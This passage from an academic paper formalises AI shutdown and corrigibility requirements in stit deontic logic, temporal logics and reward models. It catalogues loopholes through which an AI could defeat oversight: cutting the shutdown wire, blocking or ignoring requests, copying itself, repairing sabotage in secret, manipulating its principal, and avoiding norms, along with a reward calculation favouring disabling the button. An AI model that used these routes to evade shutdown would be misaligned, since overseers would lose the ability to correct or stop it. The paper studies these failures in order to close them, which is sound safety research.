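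One reply is that the original duty still holds alongside the weaker one. If A copies itself instead of stopping, it fulfils the duty to stop or copy itself but violates the duty to stop. A also has no permission to copy itself. For Lyon and van Berkel, A has permission to see to φ if φ is true on at least one ideal history. If A stops on every ideal history, and can't both stop and copy itself, it copies itself on none of them. In English, "you ought to take the train or the bus" suggests that either will do, but the formula doesn't imply this.

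The reply works as long as engineers test a system against the original duty. If they test it only against something the duty entails, a system that copies itself can pass. Rewriting the duty with dstit doesn't remove this danger. If A has a third option, such as carrying on as before, then deliberatively seeing to it that it stops still entails deliberatively seeing to it that it stops or copies itself.

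A stronger objection is to the principle behind the paradox, that whatever follows from a duty is also a duty. *Monotonicity and Inadvisable Oughts* (2020) points out that actualists, who judge an option by how the agent would actually carry it out, must reject this principle. Suppose the red cable is idle and the green one carries the shutdown signal, and that A would pick the green one if it unplugged a cable. A ought to unplug the red cable, which entails unplugging a cable. But actualists deny that A ought to unplug a cable, because A would then disconnect the shutdown signal.

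McNamara notes that the gambling problem also relies on this principle. The argument infers that you ought to gamble from the claim that you ought to win, because winning requires gambling. If Horty gives up the principle, he loses that step, which weakens both his case against the Meinong-Chisholm thesis and his motivation for replacing it with the dominance ought.

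## Obeying a request and repairing a broken safeguard

A duty to stop matters only if A can refuse. In the original button case it can't, because the wire stops A whenever P presses at m1. Now suppose the wire carries only a message. After Keep and Press, A reaches a further moment, m2, and chooses Stop or Continue:

| History | A at m0 | P's choice | A at m2 | A afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
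| r1 | Keep | Press | Stop | off |
| r2 | Keep | Press | Continue | on |
| r3 | Keep | Wait | – | on |
| r4 | Cut | Press | – | on |
| r5 | Cut | Wait | – | on |

P's choice to press at m1 is {r1, r2}, and A stays on in r2, so pressing no longer guarantees shutdown. Waiting doesn't guarantee it either, so ◇[P cstit: F *off*] is false at m1, as it is at m1′.

This undermines the ban on interference, which forbids A from seeing to it that P has no choice that guarantees shutdown. At m0 it is already settled that P will have no such choice at the next moment, whatever A does to the wire. A can't deliberatively see to something that is already settled, so A can cut the wire without violating the ban.

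### Control that depends on A's policy

P and A can still bring about a shutdown together at m1, but not at m1′. The ordinary group operator doesn't capture this difference because it combines only simultaneous choices, and Press and Stop happen at different moments.

Strategic stit combines choices over time. A strategy specifies what an agent will do at every moment it might reach. In *Representing Strategies*, Duijf and Broersen (2016) evaluate formulas relative to the agents' current strategies as well as the moment and the history. [A sstit: φ] is true if φ holds on every history that remains open while A sticks to its current strategy, whatever everyone else does.

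At m1, the pair {A, P} has a joint strategy that guarantees shutdown: P presses and A then stops. At m1′ the pair has none. A ban on interference that suits requests is therefore

G ¬[A dstit: X ¬◇[{A, P} sstit: F *off*]]

Cutting the wire violates this ban and keeping it intact does not. But an A that keeps the wire and ignores every message passes too, because the pair could still shut A down if A cooperated. To judge A's policy, we can adapt the group formula for the jammer:

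⟨A sstit⟩[{A, P} sstit: F *off*]

In words, given A's actual strategy, P has a strategy that completes the shutdown. Both formulas are new combinations of published operators.

An obedient A and a defiant A both keep the wire, but only the obedient one would stop if asked. If P waits, both produce r3. In plain temporal stit, truth depends only on the moment and the history, so no formula can distinguish the two at m1 on r3. In strategic stit, the formula above is true there for the obedient A and false for the defiant one. P's control lasts only as long as A's policy does, and P can't discover the policy by watching r3. If A rewrites its own code between m1 and m2, its earlier policy no longer guarantees what it will do.

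### If asked, stop

People usually explain a strategy as a list of rules of the form "if p, do q". Broersen (2009), in *Making strategies more explicit (but not too much)*, shows how to write the performance of such a list in strategic stit. Let *asked* be true when a request has reached A, which in this case happens only at m2. A follows the rule "if asked, stop" if this formula is true at m0:

[A sstit: G(*asked* → [A sstit: X *off*])]

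The inner operator requires A to guarantee the shutdown, so a shutdown caused by a chance power cut doesn't count. The outer operator applies the rule to every history that A's strategy leaves open. Without it, the defiant A would count as following the rule on r3, because nobody asked it to stop.

Duijf and Broersen call a set of rules complete if, at every point the agent might reach, at least one rule's condition holds. "If asked, stop" is not complete, since it leaves open what A does when nobody has asked. A set of rules can also be impossible to follow, as when A must obey two principals and one asks it to stop while the other asks it to continue.

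A designer can turn the rule into a duty in two ways:

- Obligation inside the conditional: G(*asked* → O_A [A cstit: X *off*])
- Obligation outside the conditional: O_A G(*asked* → [A cstit: X *off*])

At m2, both produce a duty to stop. The request is settled by then, and in Rong and Ding's logic anything settled counts as something A ought to see to. So a duty to make "if asked, stop" true implies a duty to stop.

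They differ at m0, where placing the obligation outside the conditional strangely gives A a duty to cut the wire. With the obligation outside, the conditional has to hold throughout every allowed choice. Keep contains r2, where A receives a request and ignores it, so Keep can't be allowed. No request reaches A on either history in Cut, so the conditional is true on both. A can't guarantee by a present choice that it will freely comply later, so it can guarantee obedience now only by making sure that no request arrives.

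Applying the duty to strategies removes this absurdity. *Strategic Oughts* (2001), a chapter of Horty's *Agency and Deontic Logic*, extends what an agent ought to do at a moment to what it ought to do over a period, with strategies as functions from moments to actions. A can then fulfil the duty by keeping the wire and stopping on request, but it can also do so by cutting the wire. Putting the obligation inside the conditional leaves the same loophole, because the duty to stop applies only at m2, which A never reaches if it cuts the wire.

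### Making sure that nobody asks

*Norm Avoidance and Reinforcement Learning* (Alcaraz, Neufeld and colleagues, 2025) studies a closely related loophole. Reinforcement learning uses rewards to train an agent, which may then follow the formal rules of a norm while defeating its purpose. The thesis *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) discusses the problem at length. In one of its examples, a tram is allowed to break the speed limit only if it is running late. The tram waits at a stop to pick up more passengers, which makes it late, and then speeds.

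The thesis defines norm avoidance in terms of exceptions. An agent avoids a norm if an exception to the norm applies, the agent acts against the norm, and it lacks a good excuse. There are two possible excuses:

- Something other than the agent triggered the exception, and the agent has no compliant route to its goal.
- The agent triggered the exception on a compliant route to one of its goals, and no compliant route would have left the norm in force.

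As worded, the definition requires both excuses, but in the thesis's own test cases either one is enough. An agent is responsible for an exception if some other available action would have made it less likely.

The thesis tests three methods, each of which ranks the agent's aims and has the agent pursue a lower aim only among actions that are equally good for the higher ones. Under the simplest, Lex, the agent first minimises violations, then minimises acts against norms whose exceptions it triggered, and finally maximises reward. Lex-C adds two aims just above reward: reaching as many goals as possible, and complying with norms even when an exception applies. Lex-O also does not count an exception against the agent if the agent triggered it while properly pursuing another goal.

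In six small test cases without randomness, the policy that maximised reward behaved correctly once, Lex four times, Lex-C five times and Lex-O all six. Lex-O and Lex-C differ in the case where an agent shares energy with its neighbours and may then buy more from the national grid because it has run short. The thesis treats buying as correct, but says anyone who disagrees could use Lex-C. The cases were designed to cover the possibilities in the definition, so a perfect score doesn't show how well Lex-O would work in a larger environment.

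"If asked, stop" has no exceptions, but we can rewrite it as "stop, unless nobody has asked". Suppose P presses half the time if the wire is intact. The exception has a 50% chance of applying if A keeps the wire and 100% if A cuts it. A is therefore responsible for the exception if it cuts the wire, and staying on counts against it. Lex would make A keep the wire and stop when asked.

But if A could also beg P to press, keeping the wire without begging would make A responsible for the exception too, and Lex would require A to beg. Streit's open definition of responsibility had the same fault in the persuasion case. The thesis also doesn't cover agents that trigger exceptions for one another, such as two AIs that cut each other's wires. A simpler approach in stit is to keep the rule "if asked, stop" and add a separate ban on blocking requests, which must cover other AIs' wires as well as A's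 own. The ban doesn't rule out manipulation, which the earlier probability tests address.

### Whether A knows, and who is asking

The rule so far requires A to stop even if the request is unread in a queue. Duijf and Broersen study rules that apply only when the agent knows their conditions are true. For A, two such rules might be "if A knows that P has asked, stop" and "if A knows that P has not asked, carry on". These cover every case only if A always knows whether P has asked. When the connection fails, A doesn't know, so neither rule applies.

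A could also follow the first rule and keep running by never reading its messages. A stricter rule prevents this by requiring A to stop unless it *knows* that nobody has asked, so *asked* in the formula becomes ¬K_A ¬*asked*. The rule works like a dead man's handle, which stops a train when the driver lets go. The drawback is that every network fault also stops A.

Even if A follows its rules, it may not know that they will succeed. Duijf and Broersen point out that a strategy can ensure a result from the actual state but fail from another state that the agent can't distinguish from it. For example, if A can't rule out that there is a forgotten copy of itself on a backup server, it may stop completely without knowing that it will.

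The rule must also identify who is asking. Rong and Ding suggest a formula for legal power that connects an act with the duty it creates. Adapted to shutdown, with *press* meaning that the button goes down, it becomes

□G([P dstit: *press*] → X O_A [A cstit: X *off*])

In words, whenever P sees to it that the button is down, A has a duty at the next moment to stop. A burglar's press creates no such duty. The formula needs dstit rather than cstit because a burglar may already have jammed the button down. It would then be settled that the button is down, and under cstit P would count as making a request by doing nothing.

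This formula also closes the loophole of cutting the wire. P presses on r4, so A has a duty to stop even though no message reaches it. The model then has to give A a way to stop itself after Cut, since an agent can have a duty to stop only if it can stop. An auditor can hold A to the duty that P's act creates. But A still wouldn't know that P had pressed, so it needs a rule based on what it knows to decide what to do.

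### Obedience, vigilance and caution

Carey and Everitt define shutdown instructability in a causal model with the same order of events as the request case. A makes a first decision, P requests shutdown (H = 0) or doesn't, and A makes a second decision. A then shuts down (S = 0) or doesn't, and U is the resulting utility for P. A's policy, π, is shutdown instructable if it meets three conditions:

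- **Obedience:** P^π(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1. If an intervention makes P request shutdown, A is certain to shut down.
- **Vigilance:** As described earlier, P requests shutdown whenever stopping has the higher expected utility. A's policy must make this certain.
- **Caution:** E^π[U_{S=0}] ≥ 0. If A were shut down, P's expected utility would be at least zero, the neutral level.

Caution prevents A from making itself indispensable. Without it, A could take over a hospital's power supply, and a vigilant P would then have good reason never to request shutdown.

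Carey and Everitt prove that a shutdown instructable policy gives P non-negative expected utility. Whenever shutdown would be better than letting A continue, a vigilant P requests it and an obedient A complies. In all other cases, letting A continue is at least as good as shutting it down. The policy therefore does at least as well as always shutting down, and caution ensures that always shutting down has an expected utility of at least zero.

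Carey and Everitt's second main result concerns P's control. A policy is non-obstructive under a change in what P wants and how P behaves if it would still do at least as well as shutdown after that change. They prove that a policy is obedient and ensures vigilance if and only if it is non-obstructive under every such change that preserves P's vigilance. They use a chatbot to show how this differs from simply doing what P wants. The chatbot manipulates its user, works out what the user really values, and then does the opposite of what the user instructs. It shuts down whenever it should, but if the user came to care only about being obeyed, its expected utility would be −1, compared with 0 for shutting down.

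Of the three conditions, obedience is the easiest to express in stit. Carey and Everitt distinguish it from a weaker condition, that A never in fact ignores a request. If P never asks a defiant A to stop, A satisfies the weaker condition but is not obedient. The outer operator in "if asked, stop" makes the same distinction, because it covers all the requests that P could make under A's strategy. An intervention can also impose a request that A's policy has made impossible, whereas stit considers only histories in the tree.

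Vigilance is harder to specify in stit because P is an agent, and A can't guarantee P's free choice. In Carey and Everitt's model, P's request is a mechanism that responds to its inputs, so A's policy can ensure that P makes it. In a stit specification, vigilance therefore has to be an assumption about P's strategy, used to work out what follows if A is obedient. Broersen proposes strategic stit partly for this kind of reasoning, in which engineers verify one component while assuming that the others behave in a certain way. The condition "whenever shutdown would be better" still requires comparing expected values. A deontic stit logic with probabilities and utilities can make such comparisons in its models, but the strategic language has no terms for them.

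Caution has the same problem. Carey and Everitt note that both vigilance and caution refer to P's true utility function, and that designers who had this function could build an agent to maximise it instead. Obedience, which stit can express, doesn't require this function, but it does require a definition of shutdown.

### Repair after a violation

Obedience already requires some repair. A must have mended any break in the wire by the time P asks, because otherwise P's request doesn't lead to shutdown and A fails the test. But if A has just cut the wire, it has already violated its duty, and a specification should still cover what A ought to do next. This requires a contrary-to-duty obligation.

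Such obligations are notoriously difficult to formalise. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* recounts, Roderick Chisholm was one of the first to address the problem, in 1963. His example has four sentences:

1. Jones ought to go to help his neighbours.
2. It ought to be that if Jones goes, he tells them he is coming.
3. If Jones doesn't go, he ought not to tell them he is coming.
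4. Jones doesn't go.

The sentences seem consistent, and none seems to follow from the others. But in the simplest deontic logic, the first two imply that Jones ought to tell his neighbours and the last two imply that he ought not to, a conflict that the logic rules out.

Changing where "ought" appears in the second or third sentence doesn't help, because the new sentence then follows trivially from one of the others. If the second becomes "if Jones goes, he ought to tell them", it follows from the fact that he doesn't go. If the third becomes "it ought to be that if Jones doesn't go, he doesn't tell them", it follows from his duty to go.

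The shutdown wire raises the same problem. A ought not to cut the wire, and it ought to be that if A doesn't cut it, A doesn't report a cut. If A does cut it, A ought to report the cut. A cuts it.

Here, time removes the conflict. At m0, A ought to keep the wire and send no report. At m1′ the cut is settled, and A's duty depends on the choices it has left. Suppose that at m1′ A can reconnect the wire, report the cut or do neither. The duty to repair is then

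□G(*broken* → O_A [A cstit: X(*connected* ∨ *reported*)])

At m0, A ought to see to it that there is no report two steps later, and at m1′ it ought to reconnect the wire or report the cut. These duties don't conflict, because A has them at different moments and with different options. The formula also applies if lightning broke the wire, in which case A has violated nothing. The duty holds at every moment until the wire works again, like that of the borrower in Rong and Ding's example, who owes interest until the loan is repaid.

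The "or" in the formula means that A can cut the wire while P is asleep, secretly reconnect it before morning, and still fulfil its duty to repair. Soares and colleagues' repair condition also permits secret repairs. Designers who want to learn about every breakage should require a report in all cases.

### When the violation and the duty coincide

Distinguishing times doesn't help when the violation and the duty happen together, as Prakken and Sergot point out about James Forrester's "gentle murder" case. Smith ought not to murder Jones, but if he does, he ought to murder him gently. Smith does murder Jones, so he ought to murder him gently. Since a gentle murder is a murder, it seems to follow that Smith ought to murder Jones. Prakken and Sergot also give a version without any action, in which a holiday cottage must have no fence, but if it has one, the fence must be white.

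A shutdown button can raise the same problem. Suppose that at m0, A can leave the button's wire intact, cut it loudly (which sets off an alarm), or cut it quietly. A ought not to cut the wire, but if it does, it ought to cut it loudly.

An ordinary "if … then" can't express this condition in Rong and Ding's logic, although Broersen considers the ability to express such conditions that way an advantage of stit. In their logic, A's duties at a moment are the same whatever A does at that moment. If A cuts the wire and therefore ought to cut it loudly, then it ought to cut it, which contradicts its duty not to, so no model can make both rules true on a history where A cuts the wire. Putting the obligation outside the conditional avoids the contradiction but makes the rule useless, because A's duty not to cut the wire already implies that A ought to make "if A cuts, it cuts loudly" true, and equally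 "if A cuts, it cuts quietly".

One solution is a conditional obligation, O_A(φ | ψ), which is true if φ holds on all the best histories where ψ is true. Suppose keeping the wire is worth 10, cutting it loudly 2 and cutting it quietly 0. Then A ought to keep the wire, and given that it cuts, it ought to cut loudly, but it doesn't follow that A ought to cut. This approach requires designers to rank violations.

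*Contrary-to-duty obligations*, a 1996 article by Prakken and Sergot, argues against treating rules like the one about cutting loudly as exceptions, because logics of exceptions can't distinguish a norm that doesn't apply from one that someone has violated. This distinction is essential for shutdown. If cutting loudly were an exception to the ban, A could set off the alarm, cut the wire and be in full compliance.

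### Successors

The fifth requirement applies the other four to any system that A builds or turns itself into. Rong and Ding's language starts with a fixed, finite list of agents, so it can't refer to "any agent that A creates".

A modeller can work around this by listing possible successors in advance. A successor B has only one choice at each moment until A creates it, just as P has only one choice while asleep. Let *made* be true once B exists, and let *asked*_B and *off*_B concern requests to B and B's shutdown. A possible rule for A is

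[A sstit: G(*made* → [B sstit: G(*asked*_B → X *off*_B)])]

In words, A's strategy guarantees that if B exists, B's strategy guarantees that B stops when asked. Broersen's autonomy principle for strategic stit implies that A can guarantee that B will see to something at the next moment only by making that outcome settled. Under this requirement, A can therefore create B only if B has no real option to disobey.

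That rule may suit a simple program whose responses A has fixed completely. But if A trains B by methods that don't guarantee the result, the rule forbids A from creating B. A more practical rule might require B's probability of being obedient to meet some threshold, but then the designer has to choose the threshold and estimate the probability.

A rule that lists successors also does not cover any the model has no name for, such as the eleventh successor A builds when the model has names for only ten. Quantifiers over agents could include every successor, but even one successor brings the number of agents to three, and Broersen reports that his strategic logic has an undecidable fragment once there are three.

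Carey and Everitt avoid naming successors by defining S = 0 to mean that A *and any subagents* have shut down, so an A that leaves a subagent running is not obedient. In stit, a modeller can define *off* in the same way, so that "if asked, stop" applies to everything A and its successors build. But someone has to decide whether *off* covers a program that an engineer wrote on A's advice. The definition also covers only stopping. If B is not on the list of agents, no stit formula can forbid B to deceive P or to cut somebody else's wire.

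If agent A rewrites its own code, stit logic doesn't determine whether the result is still A or a new agent B. All of A's duties carry over if the modeller calls the result A, but they lapse if the modeller calls it B, unless a rule for successors renews them. A specification should therefore impose the same duties under either name.

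## The same requirements in temporal logics

Engineers who verify hardware and software usually write their specifications in temporal logics, which describe how a system's state may change over time. The main ones are linear temporal logic, computation tree logic and alternating-time temporal logic. If designers can express the five requirements in these logics, they have little reason to use stit.

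In these logics, whether a basic statement is true depends only on the moment, so *press* is true at n1 and n3, the moments that follow P's press on h1 and h3. The corrigibility formulas below are new applications of published operators.

### Linear temporal logic

Linear temporal logic (LTL) has the operators X, F and G but neither □ nor any stit operator. A system satisfies an LTL formula if all its histories do, as Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman explain in *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic* (2002). "Stop when asked" becomes

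G(*press* → F *off*)

This is false only on h3, where P presses a dead button, so the log of h4 would show no violation.

Checking the system in advance works better, because the check covers every history that A's policy leaves open. If the policy is to cut the wire, those histories include h3, so the system fails the check. But this works only if the model leaves P free to press. If the designer has predicted that P will wait and built that into the model, only h4 remains, and the system passes.

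LTL can also forbid the cut, with G ¬*cut*, or require a repair or a report, with G(*broken* → F(*connected* ∨ *reported*)). Both formulas are false on h4. But they cover only the kinds of sabotage the designer has named, whereas the stit ban covers any choice that guarantees P's loss of power. To cover successors, the designer can repeat the formulas with each successor's own button, but has to list the successors in advance, as in stit.

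LTL cannot express the third requirement, that P remain able to stop A. Suppose some LTL formula were true of exactly the systems in which P has this ability. It would be true of the system {h1, h2}, where A keeps the wire, and therefore true on h2. It would then be true of a system whose only history is h2, where nobody can ever press the button. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) calls tasks of this kind modal, because they concern what could happen as well as what does, and gives the example of an instruction to always be able to return to the starting state.

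### Computation tree logic

Computation tree logic (CTL) puts a quantifier in front of each temporal operator: ∀ for all continuations, or ∃ for at least one. "Shutdown always remains possible" is ∀G ∃F *off*. In the button case P has only one chance to press, so this formula is false at n2 even though A kept the wire. A fairer test is whether shutdown is still possible at the next moment:

∀X ∃F *off*

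Its truth at m0 depends on what the modeller puts in the tree.

| What the tree contains | ∀X ∃F *off* at m0 |
|---|---|
| Everything that A and P could do | false, because A could cut the wire |
| A keeps the wire, and P may press or wait | true |
| A cuts the wire, and P may press or wait | false |
| A keeps the wire, and P waits | false, because the tree has no press in it |

To judge A's policy, the tree must contain everything P could do but only what A will do. A policy that cuts the wire then violates the CTL requirement even if nobody presses the button. If the tree also contains A's unused options, an AI that would never cut the wire fails the requirement too.

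*On Module Checking and Strategies* (Jamroga and Murano, 2014) discusses module checking, which deals with some of this uncertainty. It splits a model between a system and its environment, then tests a formula against every way the environment might restrict its own choices. In the paper's example, customers of a cash machine can deposit money, so "a deposit is possible" is true of the full tree. But the machine fails module checking, because there might be an endless queue of customers who never want to make a deposit.

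Neither way of applying this to shutdown works well. If P is the environment, even a perfect button fails the test, because P might never want to press it. If A is the environment, the system fails the test whenever A can cut the wire, even if A never would. The second test suits an engineer who wants to make it impossible for A to cut the wire, but it doesn't assess A's conduct.

CTL also leaves open who can bring about shutdown. If A has an off switch that only A can reach, and its policy leaves open whether it will ever use the switch, ∃F *off* is true although P has no button. Alur and colleagues give a similar case from hardware. Engineers verified the memory protocol of the Gigamax multiprocessor with a CTL formula meant to show that no processor could be permanently blocked from a memory cell. But the formula guaranteed only that a processor could get access if all the others cooperated.

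### Alternating-time temporal logic

Alternating-time temporal logic (ATL) names the agents who have the power. The formula

⟨⟨P⟩⟩F *off*

is true at a moment if P has a strategy that leads to A being off, whatever everyone else does. Alur and colleagues describe this as a game in which one player makes P's choices at every step and an opponent makes everyone else's. The formula is true if the first player can always win. With all the agents inside the brackets, the quantifier means the same as ∃, and with none it means the same as ∀.

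A program can find where ⟨⟨P⟩⟩F *off* is true by working backwards:

1. Start with the moments at which A is off, namely n1 and those after it.
2. Add any moment at which P has a choice that leads into this set whatever the others do. At m1, pressing leads to n1, so m1 joins the set. At m1′ neither choice leads there.
3. Repeat until the set stops growing. At m0 P has no choice, and A might go to m1′, so m0 stays out.

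P can therefore guarantee shutdown at m1 but not at m1′ or m0. The requirement that P still be able to stop A at the next moment is ∀X⟨⟨P⟩⟩F *off*. As in CTL, this formula distinguishes keeping from cutting only if the model includes A's policy and omits A's other options.

If the model includes all of A's options, ATL can express what A is able to do but not which option A takes. At m0, ⟨⟨A⟩⟩X ¬⟨⟨P⟩⟩F *off* is true because A can leave P unable to bring about *off*. The formula depends only on the moment, so it is true on both h2 and h4. A designer who wants to keep the wire out of A's reach can require the formula's negation, which ATL abbreviates as AX⟨⟨P⟩⟩F *off*. In this respect, ATL is better suited to specifying containment than to specifying rules for A's conduct.

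ATL has a further difficulty with requests. In the request case, A must stop itself, and it can adopt the policy of keeping the wire and stopping when asked. P could stop an A that followed this policy, but ⟨⟨A⟩⟩X⟨⟨P⟩⟩F *off* is false at m0 because the inner quantifier again ranges over everything A could do, including ignoring the request. *Alternating-time Temporal Logics with Irrevocable Strategies* (Ågotnes, Goranko and Jamroga, 2007) studies versions of ATL in which a strategy stays in force once an agent has adopted it. The formula is true in such a version.

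### Translating these logics into stit

Stit can express everything that ATL can, given two assumptions about time and choice. The first translation concerned Marc Pauly's coalition logic, which describes what a group C can ensure at the next moment. Broersen, Herzig and Troquard (2006) translated "C can ensure φ" as

◇[C cstit: Xφ]

and proved the translation correct. They extended it to ATL in *Embedding Alternating-time Temporal Logic in Strategic STIT Logic of Agency*. There ⟨⟨C⟩⟩Xφ becomes ◇ₛ[C sstit: Xφ], where ◇ₛ means "C has an available strategy on which", and the clauses for "always" and "until" have the same form. A basic statement p becomes □p, because in stit a basic statement may differ between histories through the same moment. An ATL formula is satisfiable exactly when its translation is.

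The proof assumes that time moves in steps and that the choices of all the agents together determine the next moment. The second assumption still holds when chance affects the outcome, as with the wire cutter that sometimes slips, if we treat chance as a choice by nature.

Horty treated ◇ₛ and the strategic stit as a single operator, and ATL's quantifier also combines them. *A STIT-extension of ATL* separates them, so that ◇ₛ means that a strategy exists and the strategic stit means that the agents are performing one. ATL has no separate counterpart to the strategic stit.

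By the definitions, A has a choice that deliberatively sees to Xφ exactly when ⟨⟨A⟩⟩Xφ is true and ∀Xφ is false. ATL can therefore express this ability, including the negative condition of the deliberative stit. The only part of the stit ban it cannot express is that A is now exercising the ability.

The two approaches can also share models. Boudou and Lorini interpret temporal stit on concurrent game structures, the models that ATL uses. Their language adds agency operators to full computation tree logic, which contains both LTL and CTL. A designer with an ATL model can therefore evaluate stit formulas on it without converting it into the branching-time tree that stit usually uses. However, a stit formula is true or false of a course of events, including the choices agents make in it, while an ATL formula is true or false of a state.

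### Requirements that compare histories

The requirement that A's conduct make no difference to whether P presses is true or false of a set of histories rather than a single history. P waits on h4, but we can't tell from h4 alone whether P would have waited if A had kept the wire. Computer scientists call requirements on sets of histories hyperproperties. The standard example is noninterference, a security policy under which secret activity makes no difference to what outsiders observe.

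Clarkson, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2014), in *Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties*, point out that LTL, CTL and full computation tree logic can refer to only one path at a time. Their logic HyperLTL gives histories names, so that a formula can compare them. A version of noninterference for P's presses is

∀π ∀π′ ∃π″ (G(*cut*_π″ ↔ *cut*_π′) ∧ G(*press*_π″ ↔ *press*_π))

The formula requires that for any two histories there is a third on which A treats the wire as in the second and P presses or doesn't press the button as in the first. The button case satisfies this. For h1 and h4, for instance, the third history is h3, on which A cuts the wire and P presses. Independence of agents imposes the same condition on simultaneous choices in stit, and the formula extends it to choices made one after another.

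Suppose that A, instead of cutting the wire, can lock the button's cabinet so that P cannot press the button. With *lock* in place of *cut*, the formula is false, because there is no history on which A locks the cabinet and P presses the button. In a case this small, we could list the combinations that must be possible in CTL, but there is no such list for runs of unlimited length.

However, the formula does not rule out persuasion. P could press or wait after either Report or Persuade, though with very different probabilities after each, so all four combinations are possible and the formula is true. Probabilistic computation tree logic can express bounds on probabilities, so it could at least be used to require a minimum probability of a press.

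A stricter formula would not help either. Strategy logic, presented in *Reasoning about Strategies* (2016), treats strategies as objects that one formula can use in several places. It can therefore express the requirement that P, following the same strategy, would press under one policy of A's exactly when P would press under another. But P may follow the strategy of pressing only if A reports a fault, as a good principal should. The requirement would then forbid A from affecting whether P presses, even by truthfully reporting a fault.

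HyperLTL is more useful for the third requirement. A formula can require that for every history there is another on which A treats the wire in the same way and shuts down. The formula is true if A's policy is to keep the wire and false if A's policy is to cut it, but like the CTL version it doesn't specify who would stop A. Finkbeiner (2021), in *Model Checking Algorithms for Hyperproperties*, also counts knowledge as a hyperproperty. P knows something if it is true on every history that looks the same to P, and one could use this definition to state that P knows which button works.

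### If a storm cuts the wire

Suppose that while A is choosing at m0, a storm may break the wire. Treat the storm as a choice by nature:

| | Calm | Storm |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the wire** | P can stop A | P cannot stop A |
| **A cuts the wire** | P cannot stop A | P cannot stop A |

The ATL requirement ∀X⟨⟨P⟩⟩F *off* is false whether A's policy is to cut the wire or keep it, because the storm may break the wire even if A keeps it. The requirement therefore doesn't distinguish an AI that leaves the button alone from one that disables it. Checking ⟨⟨P⟩⟩F *off* after the outcome doesn't help, since it is false in three of the four cells, regardless of what broke the wire.

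The stit ban forbids [A dstit: D], where D is P's loss of the power to stop A at the next moment. Suppose A keeps the wire and the storm breaks it. A's choice also contains the calm histories, on which P can stop A, so A has not seen to D and has obeyed the ban. If A cuts the wire, D is true on every history in A's choice, with or without a storm. D was also not settled, because A could have kept the wire in calm weather, so A has seen to D and violated the ban.

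Stit therefore adds a way to express whose choice guaranteed an outcome. Adding a label such as *cut by A* to a temporal model also gives the right result, but the modeller has to attribute the outcome by hand, and do so again for every other way of disabling the button.

An engineer can get some of this more simply by assuming calm weather, putting A's policy into the model and checking the ATL requirement again. Keep now passes and Cut fails, as under the stit ban. Broersen, in *CTL.STIT*, notes that the ATL checker Mocha supports this sort of reasoning, because users can encode a component's behaviour in the model. He objects that the assumption then isn't part of the formula, so one cannot reason about it in the logic. For a single AI and a short list of outside threats, that seems a minor drawback. It becomes more serious when several AIs can cut wires and the designer wants one specification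 that assigns responsibility among them.

Attribution is also possible without stit. In *Causes and Strategies in Multiagent Systems*, Kerkhove, Alechina and Dastani (2025) build game models from causal models, so that an agent's move corresponds to an intervention on a variable. They can then use an existing theory of causation to determine the effects of strategic decisions.

### Whether attribution is what a designer wants

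The designer may want P's ability preserved no matter who or what threatens it, since knowing that the weather disabled the button is little help to a principal facing a dangerous machine. For that purpose, the ATL requirement gives the right result. Its failure in the storm case shows engineers that they need to bury the wire or install a second one. The storm does not violate the stit ban, so checking the ban would not reveal the problem.

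This is a good argument for applying the ATL requirement to the whole installation, but not for making it A's duty. A could not guarantee it against a storm or lightning, and an AI that had to preserve P's ability against every threat would have a reason to control whatever might threaten that ability, including a principal who decided to remove the button. A specification needs the temporal formula to test whether P is safe, the stit formula to test whether A acted as it should, and a duty to repair the wire once the storm has passed.

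Temporal logics also have mature checking tools. Alur and colleagues wrote in 2002 that industrial designers were increasingly using SPIN for LTL and SMV for CTL to find errors. Besides Mocha, the tools for ATL include MCMAS, in development since 2004, and *CGAAL* (2023), which distributes the checking over several machines. Boudou and Lorini wrote in 2018 that the computational properties of stit had been studied far less than those of ATL, and gave this as one reason for stit's limited use in multi-agent systems.

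### The cost of checking

Model checking means testing whether a formula holds in a given finite model. For ATL, the time this takes grows only in proportion to the size of the model and the length of the formula, which is fast for a logic that quantifies over strategies. But the model may be huge, because its size typically grows exponentially with the number of variables in the system's description. Thirty on/off variables can produce over a billion states.

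More expressive languages cost more:

- Full computation tree logic is PSPACE-complete, so the memory required grows polynomially, but all known methods may take exponential time.
- Module checking for CTL takes exponential time in the worst case, as Jamroga and Murano report, even though ordinary CTL checking takes polynomial time.
- ATL with unrestricted combinations of temporal operators takes doubly exponential time.
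- For HyperCTL, a branching-time logic of hyperproperties, no fixed number of nested exponentials is enough, according to *A Temporal Logic for Hyperproperties* (2013).

ATL loses its computational advantage if the players see only part of the system's state. Alur and colleagues show that model checking is then undecidable in general, though they identify a special case in which it takes exponential time. In the example of the red and green buttons, P had a strategy for stopping A but didn't know which button to press. The version of ATL that is easier to check assumes that players see the whole state, so it would count P as able to stop A.

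The results for stit mostly concern satisfiability, so it would be unfair to compare them with the low complexity of checking one finite model in ATL. Rong and Ding show that satisfiability is decidable for their temporal logic of duties, which includes an operator for all the agents acting together, but it is undecidable for HyperLTL.

The table compares how far each language can express the five requirements. It splits interference into disabling the button and influencing P. "Stit" means temporal stit without probabilities or beliefs.

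| Requirement | LTL | CTL | ATL | HyperLTL | Stit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop when asked | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes, and by A's own choice |
| Do not disable the button | named methods | named methods | named methods, or A's inability to do it | named methods | any method certain to work |
| Make no difference to P's presses | no | not in general | not in general | yes, except for changes in probability | not in general |
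| Keep the principal able | no | someone can stop A | P can stop A | someone can stop A | P can stop A |
| Repair | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes, and by A's own choice |
| Bind successors | those listed | those listed | those listed | those listed | those listed |

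## The same requirements as rewards and utilities

Developers often train agents with rewards rather than formulas. The usual model is a Markov decision process (MDP), which specifies the states a system can be in, the agent's available actions, the probability of each next state and the reward for each step. A policy determines what the agent does in each state. The aim of training is to find a policy with a high expected total reward, where a reward t steps away is multiplied by γᵗ, for some discount factor γ between 0 and 1. If a reward could capture the five requirements, developers could train for them directly. The calculations below for the button case are new illustrations of published proposals.

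### Why a reward for the task discourages shutdown

Suppose A receives a reward of 1 for every step on which it runs and 0 once it is off. With γ = 0.9, running forever is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. If P presses the button with probability p, keeping the wire is worth 10(1 − p) and cutting it is worth 10. A therefore gains by cutting the wire as long as the act of cutting reduces its expected reward by less than 10p, even though the reward function has no term for the button.

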